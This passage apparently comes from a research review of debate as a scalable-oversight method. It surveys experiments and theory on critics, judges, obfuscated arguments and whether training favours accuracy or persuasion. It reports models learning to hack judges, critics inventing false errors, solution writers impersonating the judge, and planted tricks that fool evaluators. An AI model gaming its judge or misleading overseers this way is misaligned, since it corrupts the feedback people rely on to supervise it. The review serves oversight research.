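This seems to conflict with the result of Arnesen and colleagues, whose judge did better when it heard two advisers side by side. But those advisers always defended opposite answers, exactly one of which was right, while two solutions from the same model are often both right or both wrong. If each solution has an independent 70% chance of being correct, exactly one is correct in only 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In the other 58%, the judge can only choose by something other than the correctness of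 the answer, such as style, and training rewards whatever that is. The 58% is probably higher in practice, because a model's solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

A critic avoids this problem because it argues against every solution, whether or not a better one is available. The comparison was only a preliminary experiment, though, and it held back no problems to test generalization. It also tested only one way of presenting two answers.

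### Whether the critic has to improve too

The argument for debate assumes that the critic improves along with the system it criticizes. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. (They also report that debate training restored accuracy in models that began with instructions to answer wrongly.)

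A team at Arcadia Alignment reached a different result with less compute in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller open model estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading a critique. The researchers could then separately vary how strongly they selected solutions and critiques. When selection is strong for both, the judge reads each solution with one of its most damaging critiques, and the solution it still rates most likely to be correct wins. This is a small version of the ∃x ∀y rule from the original proposal for debate.

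The experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, drawn from programming, visual puzzles about coloured grids, and formal proofs in the Lean language. With no critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval, so it was increasingly favouring wrong answers that the judge mistakenly approved. Adding a critic prevented this decline, even without selection among its critiques. Selecting the critic's strongest critiques then made no measurable difference overall.

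Debate still did better on programming and puzzles when Sonnet could use as much text to think about its solution as a whole debate would take, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more text that had taken more computation to write. On the proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

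One programming problem is to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. Sonnet's program used a formula that fits the sample answer but is wrong in general. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique worked through this case, also got 6, and found no error. The judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critique got 4 for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

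The post presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the case does break the formula. But the correct figure is 5, because the first move reaches the end of one arm and reaching the end of the other takes four more moves on average. The strong critique deserved to win, but its calculation was wrong. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, so it could hardly have checked the calculation. A critic who calculated 4 for a correct program might have won just as easily, which would matter a great deal under longer training.

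The two findings about critics may both be right. Selection picks from a fixed set of solutions to one question, and an ordinary critic may handle nearly all of them. Training can produce new solutions that defeat that critic, and then the critic has to be trained too. The Arcadia team similarly suggests that an improved critic may help only once the system has started to exploit the unimproved one. Their method could also have missed small effects, because strong selection leaves few critiques to average over. A follow-up comment under the post attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging over many of them, and little to choosing the harshest.

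### Human judges and model judges

Most of the evidence on optimized debates comes from model judges. Sorting examples by judge and by type of optimization shows where the evidence runs out:

| | Ordinary arguments | Arguments selected from many drafts | Trained arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge one adviser | Carro and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
| People judge a debate | Carro and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | No experiment found |
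| Models judge one adviser | Carro and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment | Arnesen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues |
| Models judge a debate | Carro and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment | Arnesen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues |

The best-supported finding about human judges is that, when software checks the quotations, they are more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found a gap of ten percentage points, as did Michael and colleagues. The evidence is less clear when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge, as in the study by Carro and colleagues. None of these studies measured how people's accuracy changed with the amount of optimization.

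With model judges, there is evidence that debate holds up better than a single adviser under optimization against the judge, both by selection and in training. This evidence comes from few research groups and mostly from tasks with a short, definite answer. Not every model judge benefits from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after the debates run by Carro and colleagues, and its accuracy fell about as much after consultancies (from 84% to 77%).

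Human judges might shift the results in either direction. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and their human judges knew much less about the topics than their model judges did. People also judged the debates in Khan and colleagues' study better than models did. But a trained debater might find weaknesses in people that a model judge doesn't have, such as fatigue or a liking for flattery.

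The missing experiment would put trained debaters in front of human judges. It would compare a lone adviser with a debate, each before and after training, to test whether training lowers people's accuracy more with the lone adviser. To detect a ten-point difference between these two effects, researchers would need roughly 450 judgments in each of the four conditions, or 1,800 in all. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 over their whole project, so that number is not prohibitive.

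Training the debaters on human verdicts would cost far more. Arnesen and colleagues used about 7,500 pairs of speeches in each of two rounds of training, and Kenton and colleagues needed eight verdicts for every solution. Michael expects debate to need as much investment in human feedback as RLHF now receives. Researchers could train against a model judge and use people only for the final test, much as Wen and colleagues did for single answers. But a lone adviser trained on one model's verdicts may be less persuasive to people than one trained on human verdicts, so this cheaper method could make single answers look safer than they are.

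## When rebuttal fails to protect the truth

A critic gets the same reward for convincing the judge whether its objection is sound or not, so it can introduce errors as well as expose the other side's. Sound objections may not win more often, for instance because the critic can't find the flaw or the judge can't tell a real flaw from an invented one.

### A critic that knows no more than the judge

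In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and a weaker one judge whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. In the consultancies, the strong model argued for its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it disagreed with. The judge could see everything the critic could. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

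The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairs, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, both within chance. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge who always agreed with the author could be 61% accurate on the puzzles but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

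Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This seems to be measured as a share of all verdicts, not just those on wrong solutions, because overall accuracy rose by about as much. In the larger pair of Qwen models, only 26% of solutions were wrong, so even a 7.3-point fall would mean that the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by about 28 points. The truth advantage, calculated from figures in their forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rose by 26 to 29 points in the three pairs that benefited and by no more than about two points in the others.

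Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. General ability didn't predict the result. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited from a critic, but a small Qwen model could solve 52% of the programming problems and did not.

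Even the judges that benefited may have done little checking. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this gap arises because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly endorsed whatever the critic said.

That matters for the rebuttal model, in which f is the chance that a true answer is rejected because of a false objection. If a critic objects to only 10% of correct solutions and the judge believes 60% of those objections, f is 0.06. If training rewards the critic for objecting every time, and its objections remain as convincing, f rises to 0.6. An honest critic can therefore make a gullible judge look reliable. A commenter on the post complained similarly that this was a grader with extra steps rather than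 an adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test it under training.

Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, as in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. The forum post also tests three pairs of models on competition mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy for two of them. In one of those two, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after hearing only the author argue, and 0.750 after reading the solution alone, so the critic only undid the harm from the author's advocacy.

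Stronger critics are an obvious remedy, but knowledge alone may not be enough. Among misjudged debates, Khan and colleagues found poor quotations in 67%, even though the debaters had read the story. In 26%, the correct side had failed to respond adequately to its opponent.

Elasky and colleagues propose an audit before anyone relies on debate. Developers would check whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge tests what the critic says. Both conditions held in the pairs that benefited and failed in the pairs that didn't, so these five pairs can't show which condition matters more. The audit needs questions with known answers, and a critic that passes before training might not pass afterwards.

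### A critic that wins by misleading

Training gives a critic an incentive to object to correct solutions. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic was rewarded for the votes that the solution lost. If 70% of solutions are correct and the judge never errs, the critic's average reward is 0.30, and it can get more only by convincing the judge that correct solutions are wrong. If training raises the share of correct solutions to 95%, an honest critic's average reward falls to 0.05, so the critic has more to gain from misleading the judge.

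Rebuttal failed to protect the truth in the early runs without a word limit, where critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem. About two thirds of the model's solutions were correct when training began, so most of those wins were probably against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues attribute the wins to the judge's bias toward long text, and think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

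Kenton and colleagues kept the contest balanced with a word limit, which they enforced by deducting reward from longer critiques. All of their debate results described earlier depend on this limit, but it may not leave a critic enough room to explain a complicated flaw. A critic can point out a wrong step in a calculation in 150 words, but might struggle to show that thirty accurate statistics about an investment fund give a misleading picture. The researchers would like a less restrictive way to balance the contest.

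Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the setup. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model and judge could already handle well, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, presumably to leave it room to improve.

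Accuracy can rise even while the judge is being deceived, because the truth advantage can stay positive when the judge rejects nearly everything. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's verdict is right only 42.5% of the time. But the judge still approves 20% of correct solutions and only 5% of incorrect ones. This 15-point advantage is larger than the ten points in the example without a rival, so the author of the solutions still gains by being right.

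A developer who wants only better solutions might accept this. But if one model learns both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, it also practises making false objections sound convincing. The prosecutors trained on Old Bailey cases kept making things up in other roles, and a dishonest critic might do the same.

The critic could instead be allowed to agree with the solution, as Elasky and colleagues did. They suggest giving neither side a reward when the two agree, and penalizing both if the agreed answer is wrong. They had not yet trained models this way, and two models that share a mistake could still both approve it. Kenton and colleagues also used known answers to train a critic to convince the judge. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent and too hard to sway.

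There is also a theoretical case for cooperation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know in advance what will convince the judge. In one of its examples, opponents who each play well by their own standard propose the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Cooperative debaters can choose replies that reveal something about how the judge decides, whereas opponents may choose replies that win the round but reveal nothing about it.

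Lechner and colleagues also object to scoring a critic by how often it loses. A critic can't avoid losing to a correct answer backed by an unanswerable argument, so they would count only avoidable losses. In another example, critics scored the usual way can leave the answer wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, however long training lasts. With the new score, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5. Both examples are tiny mathematical constructions with a perfect judge. In practice, developers wouldn't know which arguments were unanswerable, and cooperating systems might agree on a falsehood. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also propose collaboration, because debate rewards persuading the judge, which may not be the same as finding the truth.

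### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest critic can lose even when the judge is perfect. In the dispute over counting primes, Bob won because he always knew which half contained Alice's error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which the critic doesn't know which part contains the error.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges, each equally likely to contain one, and says that neither does. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks in the same way. After twenty guesses, he has about one chance in a million of still being in a range that contains a factor. Otherwise, he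 ends up challenging a true claim, and Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since Bob could explain the quick test and persuade the judge that it is much simpler than searching for factors. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs. The liar can build the argument from many plausible claims that would support the answer if they were all true, without knowing where the error is.

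The judge sees a long argument and a critic who says that something in it must be wrong, without saying which step. If one of the argument's hundred steps is false and the conclusion depends on all of them, checking ten at random finds the false one 10% of the time. Otherwise, the argument looks just like an honest one. The judge can't just side with the critic, because a dishonest critic could make the same objection to any long, correct argument.

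Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or still holds when several steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and its conclusion fails only if at least twenty are false. If the conclusion did fail, a judge who checked ten steps at random would find a false one about 90% of the time. But honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest arguments in the experiments had about thirty steps when less than half of each was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. If each of sixty steps had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only 55% of the time.

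*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why such length may be unavoidable. An AI system may reach its answer through a fairly short calculation that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is too long to write out. Debate was supposed to solve this problem by examining only a small part of the long version, but that works only if someone knows which part to examine.

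*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true and how the parts depend on one another. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

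Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither player knows which it is. Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance, because it needs all ten. Alice can pick a claim that is probably true and say that 90% is too low, but she is rewarded for correcting an error of only ten points. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about one point. An honest Alice does better because she knows which of Bob's probabilities are wrong, and later rounds carry larger rewards.

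The protocol protects Bob from obfuscation whatever Alice does, but it protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a limited doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so doubt about the conclusion can be at most four times the doubt about each study. If an argument has a hundred steps and needs all of them, doubt about the conclusion can be a hundred times the doubt about each step. The protocol rejects arguments like this even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Alice can still win if she finds a more stable argument for the same answer.

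So far, the case for the protocol is mathematical, and the first version of its main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. Under the corrected theorem, Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided she breaks each claim into a small, fixed number of parts. Going from five parts to ten multiplies the bound on his computation by about 65,000. The guaranteed reward for honesty can be tiny. With five levels of argument and a stability factor of four, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, and training would have to detect a difference that small. The theorem also assumes that the person who judges the final claim gets it right.

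### A judge with predictable errors

People's judgment can depend on how debaters argue as well as on what they say. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two language models. In most debates, one side used a persuasive technique unrelated to the evidence: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or heavy emphasis on what readers had seen first. The side using the technique accused the true culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

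The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. If judges would otherwise choose the truth 52% of the time, a shift of 8.6 points means they would choose it about 61% of the time when the honest side uses a technique and 43% when the liar does. The truth advantage would then be 21 points in the first case and −13 in the second.

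The starting figure of 52% is roughly what people achieved in the study. It is low because the researchers made the questions hard by pairing the true culprit with the innocent suspect whom the stories' readers had most often thought guilty. They also kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six model judges, so it might have had less effect in randomly chosen debates. But the debaters could not invent evidence, and nobody had trained them against human judges, so a real liar could be more effective.

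Accuracy was 63% when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order within each never changed, so the two in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier.

Only one side of each debate used a technique. If training taught both sides the same tricks, the effects might cancel, which is one reason to have a rival. A rival might also warn the judge about the tricks. People who correctly identified the side with the manipulative style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered this question after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. People who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for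 the others, but nobody tested whether telling judges to focus on such evidence would help. The researchers suggest checklists like those that have made courtroom judges' verdicts more consistent.

Some errors come from what the judge already believes. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy slightly when the judge began with a well-founded belief (from 91% to 93%) and lowered it when the judge began with a mistaken one (from 13% to 8%). A lone consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the initial belief was well-founded and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was mistaken. Hearing both sides may just give a judge with a mistaken belief better arguments for keeping it.

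Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing more capable systems, that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Irving and colleagues had already suggested using several judges in the original debate proposal. But a jury, like pooled raters, can amplify a bias that its members share.

Language models on a jury tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors within juries made up of a single Qwen model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes contain about as much information as one independent vote. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% as a jury of five. Combining different models may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right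 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top models mostly made the same mistakes. When models discussed their verdicts, they did worse than the best of them did alone.

More varied groups seem to judge somewhat better. Carro and colleagues found that panels of three model judges were right 60% of the time before any debate when their beliefs differed, and 51% when their beliefs were similar. A mixed group of people might share still fewer errors, but none of these results comes from a human jury facing debaters trained to persuade it.

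Developers could also avoid the questions that people judge badly. Irving and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions these are may be enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sets a more ambitious goal, a procedure that remains safe as a whole even if people always answer some of its questions wrongly. That would require changing how the debate is structured or how judges are trained.

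Even rare mistakes by the judge could lead to many wrong answers. If the best learner might have to make m mistakes with a perfect judge, Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × m. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the number is roughly k + √(k × m) + m. If m = 20 and the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds (1%), then, ignoring constants, the debaters answer wrongly in about 2,000 rounds (20%), compared with about 165 for ordinary learning.

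A likely reason is that debaters never see the correct answer, only a verdict on one exchange, so they can't easily recognize a mistaken verdict. But these are worst cases, on problems the researchers built to be difficult. In a simpler example from the same paper, wrong verdicts are only guaranteed to cause about 1.5 times as many mistakes. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to what happens when developers train a language model.

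### What the failures do to the rebuttal condition

The rebuttal condition was p_f·d·b > p_t·f, so real flaws that the rival finds (d) and the judge believes (b) must outweigh false objections that succeed (f). The figures below are invented and use the same judge as before, whose truth advantage without a rival is 10 points.

| What goes wrong | Change in the condition | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
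| Nothing | d = 0.8, b = 0.7, f = 0.1 | 36.6 points |
| The critic knows little more than the judge | d falls to 0.2 | 11.4 points |
| The critic learns to mislead | f rises to 0.6 | 1.6 points |
| Nobody can locate the flaw | d falls to 0 | 3 points |
| The judge already believes the false answer | b falls to 0.3 and f rises to 0.4 | −3.6 points |

An ignorant critic wastes effort but does little harm as long as the judge also resists its false objections. In the last three rows, the judge would do better without a critic. Persuasive techniques can raise either b or f, depending on which side uses them. Prover-estimator debate removes the need for a high d, but it raises f for true answers that rest on fragile arguments, because it rejects them. The result of Lechner and colleagues concerns how many wrong answers the debaters go on to give after each wrong verdict. It leaves these terms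 unchanged, but it means that a value of f that looks harmless in the table could still do harm in training.

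## Whether becoming correct is the cheapest way to gain approval

The truth advantage measures how much approval a rise in accuracy brings, but not how much training that rise takes. If training improves persuasiveness much faster than accuracy, most of the extra approval may come from persuasive errors, even though raters favour the truth.

The same problem arises with tests that people can cheat on, which researchers study as strategic classification. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) write in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that people typically act dishonestly when that is easier than genuine effort. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) assumes that people weigh the increase in their chance of acceptance against the effort it takes. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), people work on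 whichever feature raises their score most for the effort, and the original test is the best one if that feature reflects real ability. If it doesn't, the examiner can raise the pass mark by the amount that cheating adds to a score. The test then picks out the qualified people again, but it doesn't encourage anyone to become qualified.

Each training step changes a language model in many ways at once, and the changes that raise approval fastest grow fastest. Training can therefore make the model more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. The "cheapest" way to gain approval here means the one that takes the fewest training steps.

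### What each improvement earns

In one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that readers approved, rose from 41% to 65% after training. If half the answers are correct and readers approve 75% of those, ten more percentage points of accuracy before training would add 3.4 points of approval, while the rise in the false positive rate adds 12. After that rise, the same gain in accuracy would add only one point, because readers would approve 65% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones.

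The 75% figure is probably too high. We estimated earlier that the truth advantage was 14 points before training and minus 17 points after it. At those values, ten more points of accuracy would have raised approval by 1.4 points before training and lowered it by 1.7 points after.

To compare costs, let c_a be the number of training steps needed for one more point of accuracy, and c_f the number needed for one more point of false positive rate. Accuracy brings more approval per step when

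(p_t − p_f) / c_a > (1 − a) / c_f

or, after rearranging, when

c_a / c_f < (p_t − p_f) / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the most that a point of accuracy can cost, relative to a point of false positive rate, and still be the better bargain:

| | a | p_t | p_f | Highest relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 75% | 41% | 0.68 |
| After errors become more convincing | 50% | 75% | 65% | 0.20 |
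| Judge who rejects nearly all errors | 50% | 75% | 5% | 1.40 |
| Model that is usually right | 90% | 75% | 41% | 3.40 |
| Model that is usually wrong | 10% | 75% | 41% | 0.38 |

For accuracy to be the easier way to gain approval, it has to be about one and a half times as easy to improve as persuasiveness in the first row, and five times as easy in the second. Improving either one makes further improvement of the same kind relatively more rewarding, because convincing errors reduce the approval gained from accuracy, and accuracy leaves fewer errors to make convincing. Two similar systems could therefore become very different if one finds a persuasive trick early and the other first gets better at the task.

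### When accuracy comes cheaply

Accuracy is easy to improve when the model can already find the answer some of the time. In Rad and colleagues' equation, accuracy on a question rises fastest when the model is right about half the time. With the approval rates above, it rises about eight times more slowly than at that peak when the model is right 10% of the time, and more than 600 times more slowly at 1%.

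The last few errors also take a lot of training to remove. Rad and colleagues find that if the judge sometimes rejects correct answers, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the length of training. Halving that share then means doubling the total training. With a perfect judge, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so halving it takes only about 40% more training.

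The difficulty of the problems also affects whether tricks spread. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught a small model to give an occasional empty answer of a kind that some language models accept when acting as judges. They then trained it on mathematics problems, with other language models as the judges. No such trick took hold in any of 12 runs on problems that the original model solved 76% of the time, but one took hold in 7 of 12 runs on problems it solved 17% of the time.

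Early in training, the judges that were easiest to fool accepted about 20% of answers to the hard problems and about 64% of answers to the easy ones. Under GRPO, the method that Rad and colleagues analysed, a trick that fools the judge half the time therefore scores above its group's average on hard problems and below it on easy ones. A correct answer to a hard problem also scores above average, but the model rarely produces one.

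To predict which trick would spread first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a trick spread, the first to spread had the highest product, but in only six was it also the trick the judge accepted most often. How easily a model finds a trick therefore matters, as well as how often the judge accepts it. But the researchers had to plant the tricks, because the original model used one of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and none spread in the runs without planting.

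Becoming accurate is also an easier way to gain approval when checking is easy enough that the judge already rejects most wrong answers. In the programming experiment from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, wrong programs that passed the weak tests became slightly less common during training in one of three model families. In the other two, their share stayed flat, even when the researchers trained for twice as long. Learning to exploit the tests was apparently no easier for these models than learning to program, though the errors that already passed mostly persisted.

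The dispute over the reading experiment is largely about how hard it is for a model to gain approval by becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model that can see the whole passage gains so much from answering truthfully that it is unlikely to learn the original model's bad habits. If correct answers are approved 75% of the time and incorrect ones 41%, the 23-point rise in accuracy in their repaired version would raise approval by about eight points. With the shortened passages, no amount of training could have made the model accurate on most questions.

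### When persuasion is cheaper

A wrong answer is easier to make convincing when the judge is in a hurry. The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues, for example, tried only a few simple inputs. A model that has learned to handle simple inputs is most of the way to convincing such a judge, even though it may still be far from solving the problem.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, approval lagged behind correctness on the reading questions because the model had not learned to explain its right answers. Accuracy may therefore gain little approval until the model also learns to explain its answers, and it can use the same skill to defend wrong ones.

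Persuasion also takes less training if a model can learn it once and use it everywhere. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a fifth of the problems. When they rewarded true answers, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller when they rewarded the judge's approval. They conclude that convincing or hacking a judge generalizes more easily than mathematics does. A judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

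This result suggests that a model's dishonest habits may carry over from one question to the next even better than honest ones, such as checking a sum. Optimists hope that the habits that carry over will mostly be honest. Kenton and colleagues warn that a few problems with an exploitable judge could affect behaviour on many others. The measurement may exaggerate the difference, though, because a judge who approves nearly everything leaves little room for a gap between old and new problems. The researchers say they do not yet understand why the gap is smaller.

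### Which improvement comes first

If a model can already solve many problems and rarely produces a good trick, accuracy should rise first and judge hacking should follow. A small example shows the timing. Half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge approves 75% of them. Nearly all the rest are ordinary errors with an approval rate of 41%, but one answer in a hundred is a polished error with a rate of 90%. The developer repeatedly retrains the model on the approved answers:

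| Rounds of retraining | Correct | Polished errors | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 58% |
| 3 | 84% | 3% | 71% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 75% |
| 15 | 76% | 24% | 79% |
| 30 | 17% | 83% | 87% |

Accuracy rises at first because correct answers replace ordinary errors. It peaks when the average wrong answer is as convincing as a correct one, but approval keeps rising. If polished errors were a hundred times rarer, they would overtake correct answers only about 25 rounds later, so rarity delays this without preventing it. The order reverses if correct answers are the rare ones.

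Published training curves mostly fit this. In the single-answer training by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked and then declined. By the time training was 30% complete, the model writing the solutions was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar curve for a model rewarded according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved strongly and levelled off. The researchers kept training far beyond that point, and accuracy eventually dropped sharply as the reward rose, because the model had learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions.

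Adding known answers to the evaluator's instructions for 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, and so did adding them for 1%. The second result is hard to explain by the reward alone. In the example above, the polished error leads correct answers by 15 points. If known answers decided the reward on a share k of problems, the error would stop gaining on correct answers only when

k / (1 − k) > 0.15

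which means that k must exceed 13%. At 1%, known answers can offset a lead of only about one point. Either the trick in this experiment had almost no lead, or the known answers helped in some other way. The model was evaluating its own work, so they may have kept it reliable as an evaluator.

Wen and colleagues found no early rise in accuracy, as one would expect where the model could hardly find the right answers. These accuracy curves are still weak evidence about whether becoming correct is the easiest way to gain approval. Accuracy may stop rising because the remaining problems are too hard, because a trick for gaining approval has become common, or both, and the curve would look much the same in each case.

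### Models with instructions to answer wrongly

Kenton and colleagues tested how strongly training favours correctness by instructing the model to give a wrong final answer. At first, it mostly did so, making inexplicable leaps in its solutions and sometimes mentioning that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then rewarded it for convincing the judge, as before, and its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without the instruction, whether or not there was a critic.

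The researchers suggest that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was the easier way to win. This fits the cost model, because the judge could reject clumsy errors and the model already knew a lot of mathematics. The model only had to stop following an instruction, which is much easier than learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead through training.

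Becoming correct was the easiest way to gain approval at the start of training, but not later. The model that trained alone later hacked the judge. With the weakened judge, it did so more slowly than a model without the instruction. It spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and by then its reward was already high, so hacking could increase it less.

Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and mention only serious flaws. Early in training, they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did, because conceding lost them reward. By then they behaved just like critics told to find the strongest evidence against every solution.

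Kenton and colleagues also instructed some critics to lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. These critics invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them. During the same training run, the solution writer learned to disregard a dishonest instruction, but the critic kept following its own. This difference would make sense if each role learned whatever won it the most votes. The solutions still became about as accurate as they did with an ordinary critic, so the solution writer could gain approval by being correct even when the critic gained it by being dishonest.

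### Knowing the truth and getting the judge to accept it

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues measured how hard it is to learn to persuade a judge of the truth. They trained only the critic, not the solutions' author, and based its reward on the known answers. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. They rewarded another when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

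The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, while the second improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognize the truth on these problems, and most of the difficulty seems to have been getting the judge to accept it.

Kenton and colleagues suggest the judge's stubbornness as a possible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because critics with no word limit won on almost every problem in other runs. A judge that is easy to turn against a solution can still be hard to guide towards the truth. The two rewards are also not directly comparable. If the judge follows the critic in only one case in five, a 20-point gain in the critic's classification accuracy may raise the judge's accuracy by only about four points. The second critic would then learn more slowly even if true arguments were no harder to make than false ones.

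Good explanations raise human approval of correct answers, and so increase the reward for being correct. If good explanations are hard to learn, that reward will stay low while the model learns easier ways to sound convincing.

### Measuring both sources of approval

A decisive test would record how much approval each source adds per training step. At regular intervals, researchers would have the model answer new questions with known answers and would measure its accuracy and the judge's two approval rates. Between any two measurements, the change in approval is exactly

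ΔA = (average p_t − average p_f)·Δa + (average a)·Δp_t + (1 − average a)·Δp_f

where each average is the mean of the earlier and later values. Some invented measurements show what such a record might look like. They start from a = 50%, p_t = 75% and p_f = 41%:

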